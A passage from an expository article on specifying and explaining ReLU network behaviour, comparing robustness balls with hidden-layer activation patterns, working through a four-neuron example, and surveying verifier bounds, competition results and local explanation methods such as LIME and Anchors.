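# Local input regions and hidden-layer invariants as explanations of neural network behaviour

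## Two ways to describe what a network does

An artificial neural network that classifies images takes in each image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Layers of simple units called neurons transform the list step by step into a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Anyone with the network's file can inspect every weight, but people can seldom learn from the weights why a particular picture was classified as a 7. Researchers who want exact statements about a network that are shorter than the network itself have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a particular output for any input that satisfies them.

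One approach puts the condition on the input. It draws a small region around an input with a known right answer and requires the same answer throughout the region. For example, every image that differs only slightly in each pixel from a given 7 must also be classified as a 7. The other approach puts the condition on the hidden neurons, the ones between input and output. It looks for a state of these neurons that many inputs share, even if they look very different, and that guarantees the same answer for all of them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls the two approaches "data as specification" and "neural representation as specification", and favours the second. It argues that small neighbourhoods make an overfitted specification, one that fits the examples at hand and little else, because new images mostly fall outside them. *Learning Minimal Neural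 Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the criticism more bluntly, describing such a neighbourhood as a "tiny convex region" that consists of the reference point plus noise.

They also grant that checking a small region is a fair test of robustness. Most work on neighbourhoods aims to rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to change the network's answer, and a small region is the right thing to check for that purpose. The disagreement is about whether small regions can also describe what the network does.

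### Neurons, patterns and regions

Most of the exact results for both kinds of description concern ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to the sum, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on if its output is above zero and off if its output is zero. The complete list of on and off states for one input is its activation signature. An activation pattern specifies the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free.

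An on neuron passes its sum along unchanged and an off neuron contributes nothing, so the network computes one linear function for all inputs with the same signature (strictly an affine one, since it may include a constant). Those inputs make up a linear region, a polyhedron with flat sides. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the input has coordinates, whatever the network's width and depth. The number of regions, however, grows exponentially with the input dimension. A network with n neurons has 2^n conceivable signatures. Many of these can never occur, as Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) note in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, but a full list is still feasible only for very small networks.

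The usual test bed is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Researchers mostly measure how close two images are by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel. All inputs within a distance ε of a reference image form its robustness ball, which is box-shaped under this distance. If the network assigns the reference image's class to every input in the ball, the image is ε-robust.

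Testing a million images sampled from the ball doesn't prove anything about the other images in it. A proof requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region and either succeeds, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task, which consists of an MNIST classifier, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Verifiers can also check statements about hidden neurons. In their 2022 experiments, Geng and colleagues forced neurons on or off by adding constraints on the neurons' outputs to an existing verifier, Marabou, which required little or no change to the program. Both approaches can therefore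 use the same verifiers to check different regions.

### Sufficiency, coverage and meaning

Any such condition can be tested for sufficiency (whether it forces the output), coverage (how many inputs meet it) and meaning (whether a person can say what those inputs have in common). These tests are easy to confuse. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, uses almost the same criteria. It holds that an explanation must be faithful to the computation, broad enough to transfer across examples and legible to people, and that any two of these are not enough.

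Sufficiency has the clearest definition, but on its own it is easy to satisfy. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set of input features a local sufficient reason if fixing those features at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the others take. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show that when all inputs have the same size, as images of fixed resolution do, a sufficient explanation always exists, because the whole input is one. For example, a list of all 784 pixel values in an image guarantees the network's answer for that image but does not explain it. With text, whose length varies, even the whole input may not be sufficient, since "great" can be a complete positive review and also part of "not great".

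The list of pixels lacks coverage. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up rule-based explanations, distinguishes coverage from precision. Precision measures how reliably a rule preserves the prediction among the inputs that satisfy it, and coverage measures how large that set of inputs is. Precision trades off against coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on such rules, observes that longer, more specific rules naturally cover less, so it looks for the shortest rule that is still precise. Seeking coverage does not require explaining the network through hidden neurons. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (2019) explains a classification by a ball and prefers the ball with the greatest coverage, because a condition that is merely sufficient could be any arbitrary piece of the class.

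Geng and colleagues compared the two kinds of region on one of the field's standard networks, which gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. In a two-dimensional slice of the network's inputs, neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23 percent of the area where the advice is "weak left". Activation patterns learned from the same points and their neighbourhoods covered 7.64 percent. This result supports the critics of neighbourhoods, but the patterns still left more than 92 percent of the area uncovered.

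A verifier cannot check whether an explanation is meaningful to people, so people have to judge that themselves. Woods and colleagues borrow a distinction from human factors research between an explanation's likeliness, the probability that it adequately accounts for the case, and its loveliness, how satisfying a person finds it. An explanation with thousands of steps may be comprehensive but useless to its reader. *XALIGN* (2026) similarly argues that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee that an explanation fits how people think or that they can act on it. In that study, domain experts therefore interpreted explanations on a real data set.

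### A network with four neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a running example small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and sorts them into class 1 or class 2. All biases are zero. With letters for the four hidden neurons, it computes:

- First hidden layer: a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
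- Second hidden layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- Outputs: y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c

For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives a = 2 and b = 0. The second layer gives c = ReLU(1) = 1 and d = ReLU(−1) = 0, and the outputs are 1 and −1. The network therefore predicts class 1, and the signature for a, b, c and d is on, off, on, off.

Class 1 wins when c is larger than d. Neuron c is on only if b < 2.5a, and d is on only if b > 5a, so they are never on together, and class 1 wins exactly when c is on. That requires 0.5a > 0.2b. If x1 + x2 is zero or negative, then b = 0 and this becomes x1 > x2. If x1 + x2 is positive, it becomes 0.5(x1 − x2) > 0.2(x1 + x2), or 3x1 > 7x2. Together, the two cases show that class 1 consists of the inputs that satisfy both x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2.

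The robustness ball of radius r around (1, −1) is a square, and the corner that leaves class 1 first as r grows is the upper left one, at (1 − r, −1 + r). There the inequality x1 > x2 becomes r < 1, and 3x1 > 7x2 becomes 3 − 3r > −7 + 7r, which also gives r < 1. A verifier could therefore prove any radius below 1. It could not prove radius 1 itself, because that square, which runs from 0 to 2 in x1 and from −2 to 0 in x2, includes the corner (0, 0), where every neuron is off and the two outputs tie at zero. With radius 1.1 it could return the counterexample (0, 0.1), where a = 0, b = 0.1 and d = 0.01, so the answer is class 2. Borderline points also cause problems in practice. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition tightened its rules on counterexamples because of small numerical discrepancies, and that points extremely close to a boundary can still change status with the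 details of the computer's arithmetic.

**The first-layer pattern.** Fixing only the first layer's pattern on this input, with a on and b off, requires x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The boundary lines cross at right angles at the origin, so the region is a 90-degree wedge opening downwards. Since b = 0 throughout, c equals 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero. The outputs are 0.5(x1 − x2) and its negative, so class 1 always wins. Both conditions are needed. Without "b off", the region would include (4, 3), where a = 1, b = 7 and the answer is class 2. Without "a on", it would include (−1, 0), where the outputs tie. An input property is a convex region that is defined by an activation pattern and guarantees an output condition. The convexity here follows from a general theorem in the same paper.

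The wedge includes (0, −1000), which no ball around (1, −1) could reach without leaving class 1. It extends this far partly because the network has no biases. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) explains that the regions of a network without biases are cones, so multiplying an input by any positive number keeps it in its region. Biases in a practical network remove that guarantee. Near (1, −1), the wedge is more restrictive. Because 1 + (−1) = 0, the input lies exactly on the wedge's edge, and the slightest increase in either coordinate moves it outside. The edge runs along the diagonal of the square, so the wedge contains only half of the robustness ball, and neither region contains the other.

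Finally, the second-layer pattern requires c to be on and d to be off. As the calculation above showed, c is on precisely when the answer is class 1, and d is then off automatically, so the region is all of class 1. Its lower boundary runs from the origin through (−1, −1), 135 degrees clockwise from the positive x1 axis. Its upper boundary runs from the origin through (7, 3), about 23.2 degrees anticlockwise from that axis, so the wedge between them is about 158 degrees.

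This is a layer property, a condition on the neurons of one hidden layer that guarantees something about the output. It joins two linear regions, the 90-degree wedge and a 68-degree region where b is on and the network computes a different function, y1 = 0.3x1 − 0.7x2. (Only six of the 16 possible signatures occur, of which two give class 1, two give class 2 and two give ties.) The joined region is convex here, but in general a layer property corresponds to a union of convex pieces in the input space, and the union need not be convex.

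The share of inputs each condition covers depends on which inputs we count. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square, first with both coordinates between −2 and 2, then with both between −10 and 10.

| Condition | Inputs that meet it | Coverage, −2 to 2 | Coverage, −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 around (1, −1) | 0 to 2 in x1, −2 to 0 in x2 | 25% | 1% |
| a on, b off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 25% | 25% |
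| c on, d off | x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2 | 43% | 43% |

On the smaller square, the ball does as well as the first-layer pattern. It does worse only as the inputs spread out, as they do in image classification, where two pictures of the same digit are usually much further apart than the radius of any ball a verifier can certify.

The last row shows why deeper conditions are appealing. One short condition on the second layer is provably sufficient for class 1 and covers every input in the class, including inputs that the first layer processes differently. But it covers the whole class because it is equivalent to the class definition. c is on and d is off exactly when y1 exceeds y2, so explaining the output by this condition only restates that y1 exceeds y2. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a property read from a layer too close to the output may span all the input properties for that output,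 which they call "uninteresting".

A sufficient condition can also be trivial at the input end of the network. For (1, −1), neither coordinate is a sufficient reason alone, since (1, 1) falls in class 2 and (−2, −1) gives a tie. The only sufficient reason is the pair of values itself, which covers a single input. Describing the input completely therefore guarantees sufficiency, and restating the prediction guarantees both sufficiency and full coverage. The third test has to distinguish a useful condition from these two, but the toy network cannot be used for this test because x1 and x2 do not represent anything.

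The risk applies to current tools. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present software that learns layer properties from data, now using numerical thresholds on neurons as well as on and off states. They typically take these properties from the dense layers close to the output, where they expect to find the logic behind the decision. They may well be right, but a person would learn more from a rule found there than from the answer "7" only if the rule picked out something narrower than the label, such as sevens with a crossbar.

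## How large the robust region around an input is

In the four-neuron network, a little algebra gave the exact radius at which the ball around (1, −1) stops being robust. Nobody can do that by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so researchers look for lower and upper bounds on the radius instead. On larger networks, these bounds often remain far apart.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write ε-robustness, also called local robustness, as a formula. With N(x) for the class that the network assigns to x, an input x₀ is ε-robust if

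for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies N(x) = N(x₀).

This formula does not include the correct answer, so a network can be robust around an input that it misclassifies. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose balls a verifier has proved robust.

If the network assigns x₀ to class i, a verifier looks for the smallest difference between the score of class i and the score of any other class anywhere in the ball around x₀. This is the worst-case margin, and the ball is robust if the margin is positive. The true radius at x₀ is the largest r for which every ball around x₀ with radius less than r is robust.

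### Attacks from above, proofs from below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the correct class's lead, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the ball. If PGD reaches a misclassified image at distance 0.1, the true radius is at most 0.1. If it finds no misclassified image, the radius may still be small, because PGD follows the local slope and can get stuck in a local minimum.

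A robustness proof gives a lower bound on the radius of the robust region. If a verifier proves that the network is robust within a radius of 0.03 around the input, the true radius is at least 0.03. If the verifier stops without an answer, we learn nothing about the network. Katz and colleagues point out that a solver that always reaches an answer could find the radius to any desired precision by binary search, but on most networks of practical size, every solver sometimes fails to reach one.

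*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes how the team behind one benchmark used both bounds to choose its radii. For each image, the team searched for the largest radius at which an attack still failed and the smallest radius at which a quick proof method failed. It then set the test radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller of these to the larger. A fixed radius for all images would have made some problems trivial and others too hard to solve.

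Two other networks from the same competition show how wide the gap can be. Both are ResNets, networks in which some connections skip layers, and both classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their developers attacked each image with 100 steps of PGD from five random starts. They also tried to prove each ball robust with CROWN, a fast and widely used baseline method. A radius of 1/255 is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

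| Network | Radius | Correct, no attack | Correct after PGD | Proved by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B (6,244 ReLUs) | 1/255 | 69.25% | 62.24% | 57.16% |
| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 69.25% | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B (14,436 ReLUs) | 1/255 | 77.20% | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 77.20% | 61.41% | 0.24% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. For ResNet-4B at 2/255, that is between 0.24 and 61.41 percent. ResNet-4B withstands the attack better than ResNet-2B does, yet CROWN proves far fewer of its images robust. A low certified rate can therefore be due to the proof method as much as to the network.

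### Why proofs fail on large networks

An exact verifier could solve an easy linear problem for each of the 2^n on-off combinations of a network's n neurons. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks has 300 hidden neurons, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, avoids most case distinctions. It first ignores the ReLU functions and solves only the linear part of the problem. The resulting bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off for inputs in the ball, so Reluplex doesn't have to consider both cases. More neurons are fixed in this way in small balls than in large ones, which is one reason local robustness is easier to prove than statements about the whole input space.

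The time a proof takes is still hard to predict. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one collision-avoidance network at radius 0.018, using a variant of the definition in which no class's score may change by more than a set tolerance. At the loosest tolerance, all five inputs passed. Four of the proofs took between 400 and 934 seconds on one machine, and the fifth took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours).

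Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It passes through the network layer by layer and computes a range that each neuron's value cannot leave. The four-neuron network is small enough to show what gets lost. Take the ball of radius r around (1, −1), with r below 1. Within it, x1 − x2 lies between 2 − 2r and 2 + 2r, and x1 + x2 lies between −2r and 2r. Neuron a therefore lies between 2 − 2r and 2 + 2r, and b between 0 and 2r. Neuron c receives 0.5a − 0.2b, which according to these ranges could be as low as

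0.5(2 − 2r) − 0.2(2r) = 1 − 1.4r.

This is positive only while r is below about 0.714. Below that radius, c must be on and d must be off, so class 1 wins. Above it, the method cannot prove this, although the true radius is 1, because the calculation pairs the smallest a with the largest b, and no input in the ball has both. Neuron a is smallest at the ball's upper left corner, where b is zero, and b is largest at the upper right corner, where a is 2.

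CROWN loses less precision because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses the ReLU function between straight lines. For b, the upper line is 0.5(x1 + x2) + r. With this line in place of b, neuron c receives at least 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.2r. The minimum over the ball is 1 − 1.2r, so the provable radius rises to about 0.833.

We can verify the remaining radii by treating the two states of neuron b separately. This neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. When b is off, c receives 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, and when b is on, c receives 0.3x1 − 0.7x2. Each expression has a minimum of 1 − r over the ball, and d stays off in both cases. Two short proofs together therefore cover every radius below 1.

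Most leading verifiers combine the two steps in this way, using a method called branch and bound. They compute a bound, split a neuron if the bound is too weak, and repeat this for both halves until every branch of the resulting tree has a proof. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, studied these trees for the verifier α,β-CROWN on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The bound did not get worse in 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the steps down a tree, depending on the network. But every split adds two new problems, and they report a tree size of 163 for one MNIST network and 2,535 for a deeper one. Their method skips intermediate steps by splitting several neurons at once, which cuts the average time by 17 to 30 percent but does not change how fast the trees can grow.

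Bounds are less accurate for larger balls because more neurons are unstable and the linear bounds on them are looser. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared bounds with the exact worst-case margin on ten MNIST images. At radius 0.01, the error of α-CROWN, an optimised version of CROWN, averaged about 7 percent of the true margin. At radius 0.1 it averaged five times the true margin, so an image with a large margin could easily look unsafe. The exact solver took an average of 161 seconds per image at radius 0.1. On CIFAR-10 its running time rose almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit.

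Li and colleagues also improved the upper bound on the worst-case margin. Their method describes each ReLU exactly by splitting its input into positive and negative parts, at least one of which must be zero. Any solution it finds is a real input to the network, so the margin at that input is a valid upper bound. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound was within 0.005 of the exact value on average, whereas PGD often missed by more than 0.2. A tighter upper bound can settle unsafe cases sooner, and it lets researchers see how much of the remaining gap comes from the proof method.

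### Distances between real images

To judge a region's coverage, we need to compare its radius with the distances between real images. Geng and colleagues (2022) computed the L-infinity distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In all ten classes, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, so a ball of radius 0.05 around one handwritten 3 contains no other 3 in MNIST.

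This is not very surprising, because the distance depends only on the pixel that changes most. Shifting a pen stroke slightly to the side turns some pixels from black to nearly white, so the distance is close to the maximum of 1, although a person would hardly notice the change. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 gives a distance of only 0.05. The metric suits attacks that spread a faint disturbance over the whole picture, but it is a poor measure of how similar two people's handwriting is.

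One of Geng and colleagues' examples shows that a better verifier would not solve the problem. They took a test image of a 1 and found the training image closest to it. They then found an altered version of that training image, at distance 0.2 from the original, which the network classified as an 8. The test image was further than 0.2 from the training image, so any ball around the training image that contains the test image also contains the altered image. The network therefore does not classify everything in such a ball as a 1.

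In their 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues extended the check to the whole test set and found that balls of radius 0.2 covered no MNIST test images, so smaller balls would cover none either. The check can only overestimate coverage because it treats every ball as robust, and at radius 0.2 many are not. In the example of the 1, a verifier found counterexamples from three classes within that distance.

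The 2022 paper gives the largest radius in the verification competition as 0.05, while the 2024 paper gives it as 0.2. For MNIST in 2021, 0.05 is right, because Bak and colleagues list radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for the fully connected networks and at most 0.04 for the other MNIST networks. The 2024 paper attributes its figure to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), which covers the competitions from 2020 to 2022, so 0.2 may come from a different year. Neither figure is a certified radius. A benchmark's radius defines the ball to be checked, and that ball may not be robust. Seven of the MNIST problems from 2021 that Geng and colleagues reused in 2022 had known counterexamples.

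Papers in this field often compare regions by volume, and the numbers become extraordinary. MNIST pixels have values from 0 to 1. If all 784 can move in both directions, a ball of radius ε takes up a share of (2ε)^784 of all conceivable images:

- at ε = 0.05, the share is 10^−784
- at ε = 0.2, it is about 10^−312

The true shares are even smaller, because most MNIST pixels are black and can only get lighter. Including balls around all 60,000 training images raises the first figure by a factor of less than 100,000. Increasing the radius by one percent multiplies a ball's volume by about 2,400. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, Geng and colleagues (2022) note that raising the radius from 0.012 to 0.12 makes the region 10^3072 times bigger. For a collision-avoidance network with only five inputs, the same tenfold increase makes the region 100,000 times bigger.

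These factors are a poor measure of coverage. The ball of radius 0.2 has about 10^472 times the volume of the ball of radius 0.05, but neither contains any test images. Almost all of the added volume consists of noisy digits that nobody would ever draw or photograph. Coverage has to be measured on real data, or at least on inputs that could plausibly occur. Area is a sensible measure for the collision-avoidance network because its few inputs describe possible flight situations.

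### Radii and certified rates in 2025 and 2026

*First Three Years* reports that the competition's networks and specifications grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022. By 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with problems that allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. They also included small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU.

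The balls around the transformers' CIFAR-10 images have a radius of 1/255, no larger than the 2021 organisers used for ResNet-4B. To make proofs feasible, the proposers cut the transformers down to two or three layers, and the resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly.

The transformer benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that a simple bound could already prove robust. The remaining cases are deliberately hard, and a verifier has 100 seconds for each. The results rank the verifiers well (α,β-CROWN came first again in 2026), but they don't measure the share of ordinary images that have a robust ball of a given size, so a tool's success rate on such a benchmark is not a certified accuracy.

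Le and Cao (2026) report recent rates on unfiltered images in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. All ten reached a test accuracy of about 99.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network. They allowed five minutes per image because the vast majority of the cases the verifier solved in the 2025 competition took no longer than that.

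| Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy thus differ greatly in certified robustness. These are ordinary, highly accurate classifiers, and the verifier can certify only about half of their images at a radius of 0.007, far below even the 0.05 used in the 2021 competition.

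The word "extreme" in the title needs some qualification. Le and Cao chose radii at which the mean rate drops steeply, by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in radius, or about 14 percent. A 14 percent difference in the radius of typical networks' robust balls is still real, but it sounds much less dramatic. The rates also count every timeout as a failure, so some of the variation may come from how easy the networks are to verify.

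Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves to check whether a seed that gave good results on one half also did so on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 96.6 percent, so some networks were consistently easier to certify than others. They repeated the experiment with networks that classified pictures of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. There the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, and at one radius the correlation fell to 31.1 percent. The best of ten seeds on one set of Mars images might therefore not be the best on another.

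Le and Cao also collected eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that the gains are unconvincing because the variation between seeds is larger than the gains. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because their ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, whereas the surveyed papers mostly use methods designed to make networks certifiable, which might vary less. But only repeated runs could show whether they do, and a gain of three points from a single seed is weak evidence.

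### What a ball can and cannot show

Even critics of small neighbourhoods accept that a ball is a fair test of robustness, and the people who use it never meant it to describe a class. Katz and colleagues chose robustness because it is desirable for every network, so engineers can check it without first specifying what a particular system should do. They describe it as a requirement that the network behave smoothly, so that small changes in the input do not cause large jumps in the output, and this requirement does not depend on how far apart two handwritten 7s are.

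Katz and colleagues note that an input deep inside a class should have a large robust ball, but that a tiny one may be acceptable for an input close to the boundary with another class. Even a perfect classifier would have small robust balls around ambiguous digits.

The maximum size of the balls depends on the distance between classes, not on the distances within a class that Geng and colleagues measured in 2022. If the two closest images from different classes are a distance D apart, each image could have a robust ball of any radius below D/2 without a conflict. Where classes are well separated, a small certified radius reflects the training or the verifier, and either might improve. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 competition was trained to be robust within a radius of 8/255, four times the radius used for most of the others. Larger balls would make a network safer against disturbances,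 but they would not necessarily reach from one handwritten 7 to another, since half the distance to another class may still be less than the distance to the nearest other 7.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a more basic objection in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. They prove that any classifier with real-valued inputs that does not always give the same answer has points with no robust ball of any radius, so it cannot be robust everywhere, whatever radius we choose. The answer must change at some point on the straight line between two inputs in different classes, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different answers.

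One example is a classifier that has a single input and changes its answer at about 0.6946. The nearest training example is at 0.7, so anyone who tests only the training examples will find the classifier robust for radii up to about 0.0054. But at the threshold, it is not robust for any radius. For images with discrete brightness levels, robustness also fails at some inputs once the radius is at least one brightness step.

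Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that the competition's method, which takes images from existing data sets, is misguided, and that any finding that a network is robust is "necessarily incorrect". The theorem does not support such a broad conclusion. It shows that some points have no robust ball, but a proof about the ball around one image remains valid even if other points have none. The competition's verifiers check particular images, and their proofs are only about those images. The theorem does rule out certifying a whole network with one radius for every possible input. Some papers have defined certified robustness this way, and Izza and Marques-Silva are right that no useful classifier can meet that definition.

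One could reply that only realistic inputs matter, and that few of them lie on a boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that researchers have to infer the distribution of realistic inputs from a tiny sample, and that an improbable input can still occur. They add that verifiers treat every point in a ball as possible, so considering likelihood only when choosing the centres would be inconsistent. This last point seems weaker than the others, because an engineer may reasonably want protection against every small disturbance of the inputs a system is likely to receive.

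Another option is the global definition proposed by Katz and colleagues, which allows two nearby inputs to have different classes as long as their scores do not differ by more than a tolerance. This removes the problem at the boundary, where the scores of two classes are nearly equal. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in scores can still change the class, which is what the user of a classifier sees. The global version is also much harder to prove, since the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. In 2017, Reluplex could handle several hundred neurons for the local version but only a few dozen for the global one.

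The theorem implies that every input strictly inside a class has some robust ball, so balls of varying sizes could in principle fill the class, shrinking towards its boundary. But nobody could list enough of them for an image classifier, since 60,000 balls of radius 0.2 contain none of the test digits. A description that covers many inputs needs regions with another shape, such as those that activation patterns define.

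Izza and Marques-Silva would keep robustness tools, but think they are best used for a different task, which is finding a small set of input features that, when fixed, is enough to guarantee the network's answer throughout the ball. A program that can decide whether a ball contains a counterexample can also do so while some features stay fixed. It finds the set by freeing one feature after another and checking for a counterexample each time.

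## Explanations that hold around one input

A proof that a network is robust within a ball around an input shows that its answer is stable there, but not which parts of the input the answer depends on. A few pixels in the crossbar of a 7 may determine the answer while the corners of the picture make no difference, yet the ball has the same radius for every pixel. Several other methods also work around one input but try to explain the answer, using an approximate formula, a rule, a list of input features or a region of the input space.

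### A simple formula fitted to nearby samples

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. LIME uses only the network's outputs. It randomly alters the input many times, records the output for each altered version, and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and a large positive coefficient means its feature raises the output around this input.

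The four-neuron network shows what such a formula captures. Near (1, −1), the score of class 1 is 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 where neuron b is off and 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 where b is on, and the boundary between the two regions runs through the input itself. If we sample the ball of radius 0.5 evenly and weight all samples equally, the best linear fit is

y1 ≈ 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.033.

The fit's coefficients are the average of those in the two true formulas and match neither. Inside the ball this hardly matters, because the fit is off by at most 0.067 and the scores lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Further away the fit can mislead. At (3, 1.5) it gives about 0.27, but both of the network's outputs are zero.

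Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that LIME assumes the network is nearly linear around the input. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each linear region, but LIME does not determine where the region around the input ends. Its coefficients therefore come with no guarantee and no stated range over which they hold.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, try to measure how far from an input its explanation still holds. They define the fidelity of an explanation at a point x as 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, where g(x) is the model's output and e(x) is the value the explanation gives. The trust region is the largest L-infinity ball around the original input in which fidelity never drops below a threshold such as 0.75. Certifying robustness is the special case in which the explanation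 is a constant.

For the formula above and a threshold of 0.75, the trust region has a radius of about 1.22. This is larger than the robust radius of 1, so the region includes inputs such as (0, 0.1), which the network assigns to class 2. The formula's score is also negative at that point, so the explanation is still accurate there even though the network's answer has changed.

The algebra is possible here only because the network is so small. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume that they can query the model but not look inside it, so they have to rely on samples. Their method tests up to Q points in a candidate ball, moves to a larger ball if no point falls below the threshold, and otherwise moves to a smaller one. With evenly spread samples, the probability of finding a point close to the worst in the region is at least

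1 − exp(−QF),

where F is the share of the region with fidelity that low. If F is one in a thousand, 1,000 queries give a probability of at least 63 percent, and 10,000 queries give more than 99.99 percent. But F is unknown, and it can be absurdly small for images. If the explanation fails only where each of 784 pixels moves in one particular direction, F is at most 2^−784, and no amount of even sampling would help. Their most elaborate strategy samples more densely around the worst points found so far, which works better in high dimensions if fidelity falls gradually towards the failures.

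In the experiments, LIME's trust regions were typically much wider than those of SHAP, which uses cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the features. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the input, but its accuracy falls faster than LIME's does farther away. For one case in HELOC, a data set of home-equity credit applications, LIME did not reach the threshold even at the applicant it was meant to explain, so it had no trust region.

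A wide trust region lets one explanation serve several inputs. On HELOC, reusing explanations saved about 80 percent of the queries, which is useful because LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default. The coverage was generous, though. An applicant counted as covered if the top 60 percent of that applicant's features, as ranked by LIME, fell inside the region. Explanations computed separately for applicants inside a region shared 85 percent of their top five features with the certified explanation, and those for random applicants outside shared 77 percent. Much of the explanation would therefore have been the same for almost anyone in the data set. (The model was a set of decision trees, so these figures say little about neural networks.)

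### Rules that are right most of the time

Two years after LIME, the same three researchers published Anchors, which replaces LIME's formula with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input, such as the presence of particular words in a review or patches of an image, under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. The method adds one condition at a time and samples altered inputs that still satisfy the rule. It stops when it has high statistical confidence that the share of such inputs with an unchanged prediction, called the rule's precision, is above a chosen level, such as 95 percent. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one that covers the most inputs. Unlike a LIME formula, an anchor has a clear boundary, so a reader can tell whether it applies to a new input.

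Bassan and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that high-precision explanations often fail a test of sufficiency. They ran Anchors on 100 images from each of three data sets and tested whether the selected pixels were sufficient when all other pixels could change very slightly. The explanation was sufficient for 25 percent of the MNIST images, 17 percent of the GTSRB traffic signs, and 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. SIS, another sampling method, did slightly worse on all three.

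This test is harsh because a rule with 95 percent precision may fail for one sample in 20, and a single failure anywhere makes it insufficient. Anchors is fast, taking about a second per image or less, but the pixels in an anchor are usually not sufficient on these networks.

### Input features that provably fix the answer

A verifier can replace the samples. For an input v and a radius ε, we look for a set S of features such that

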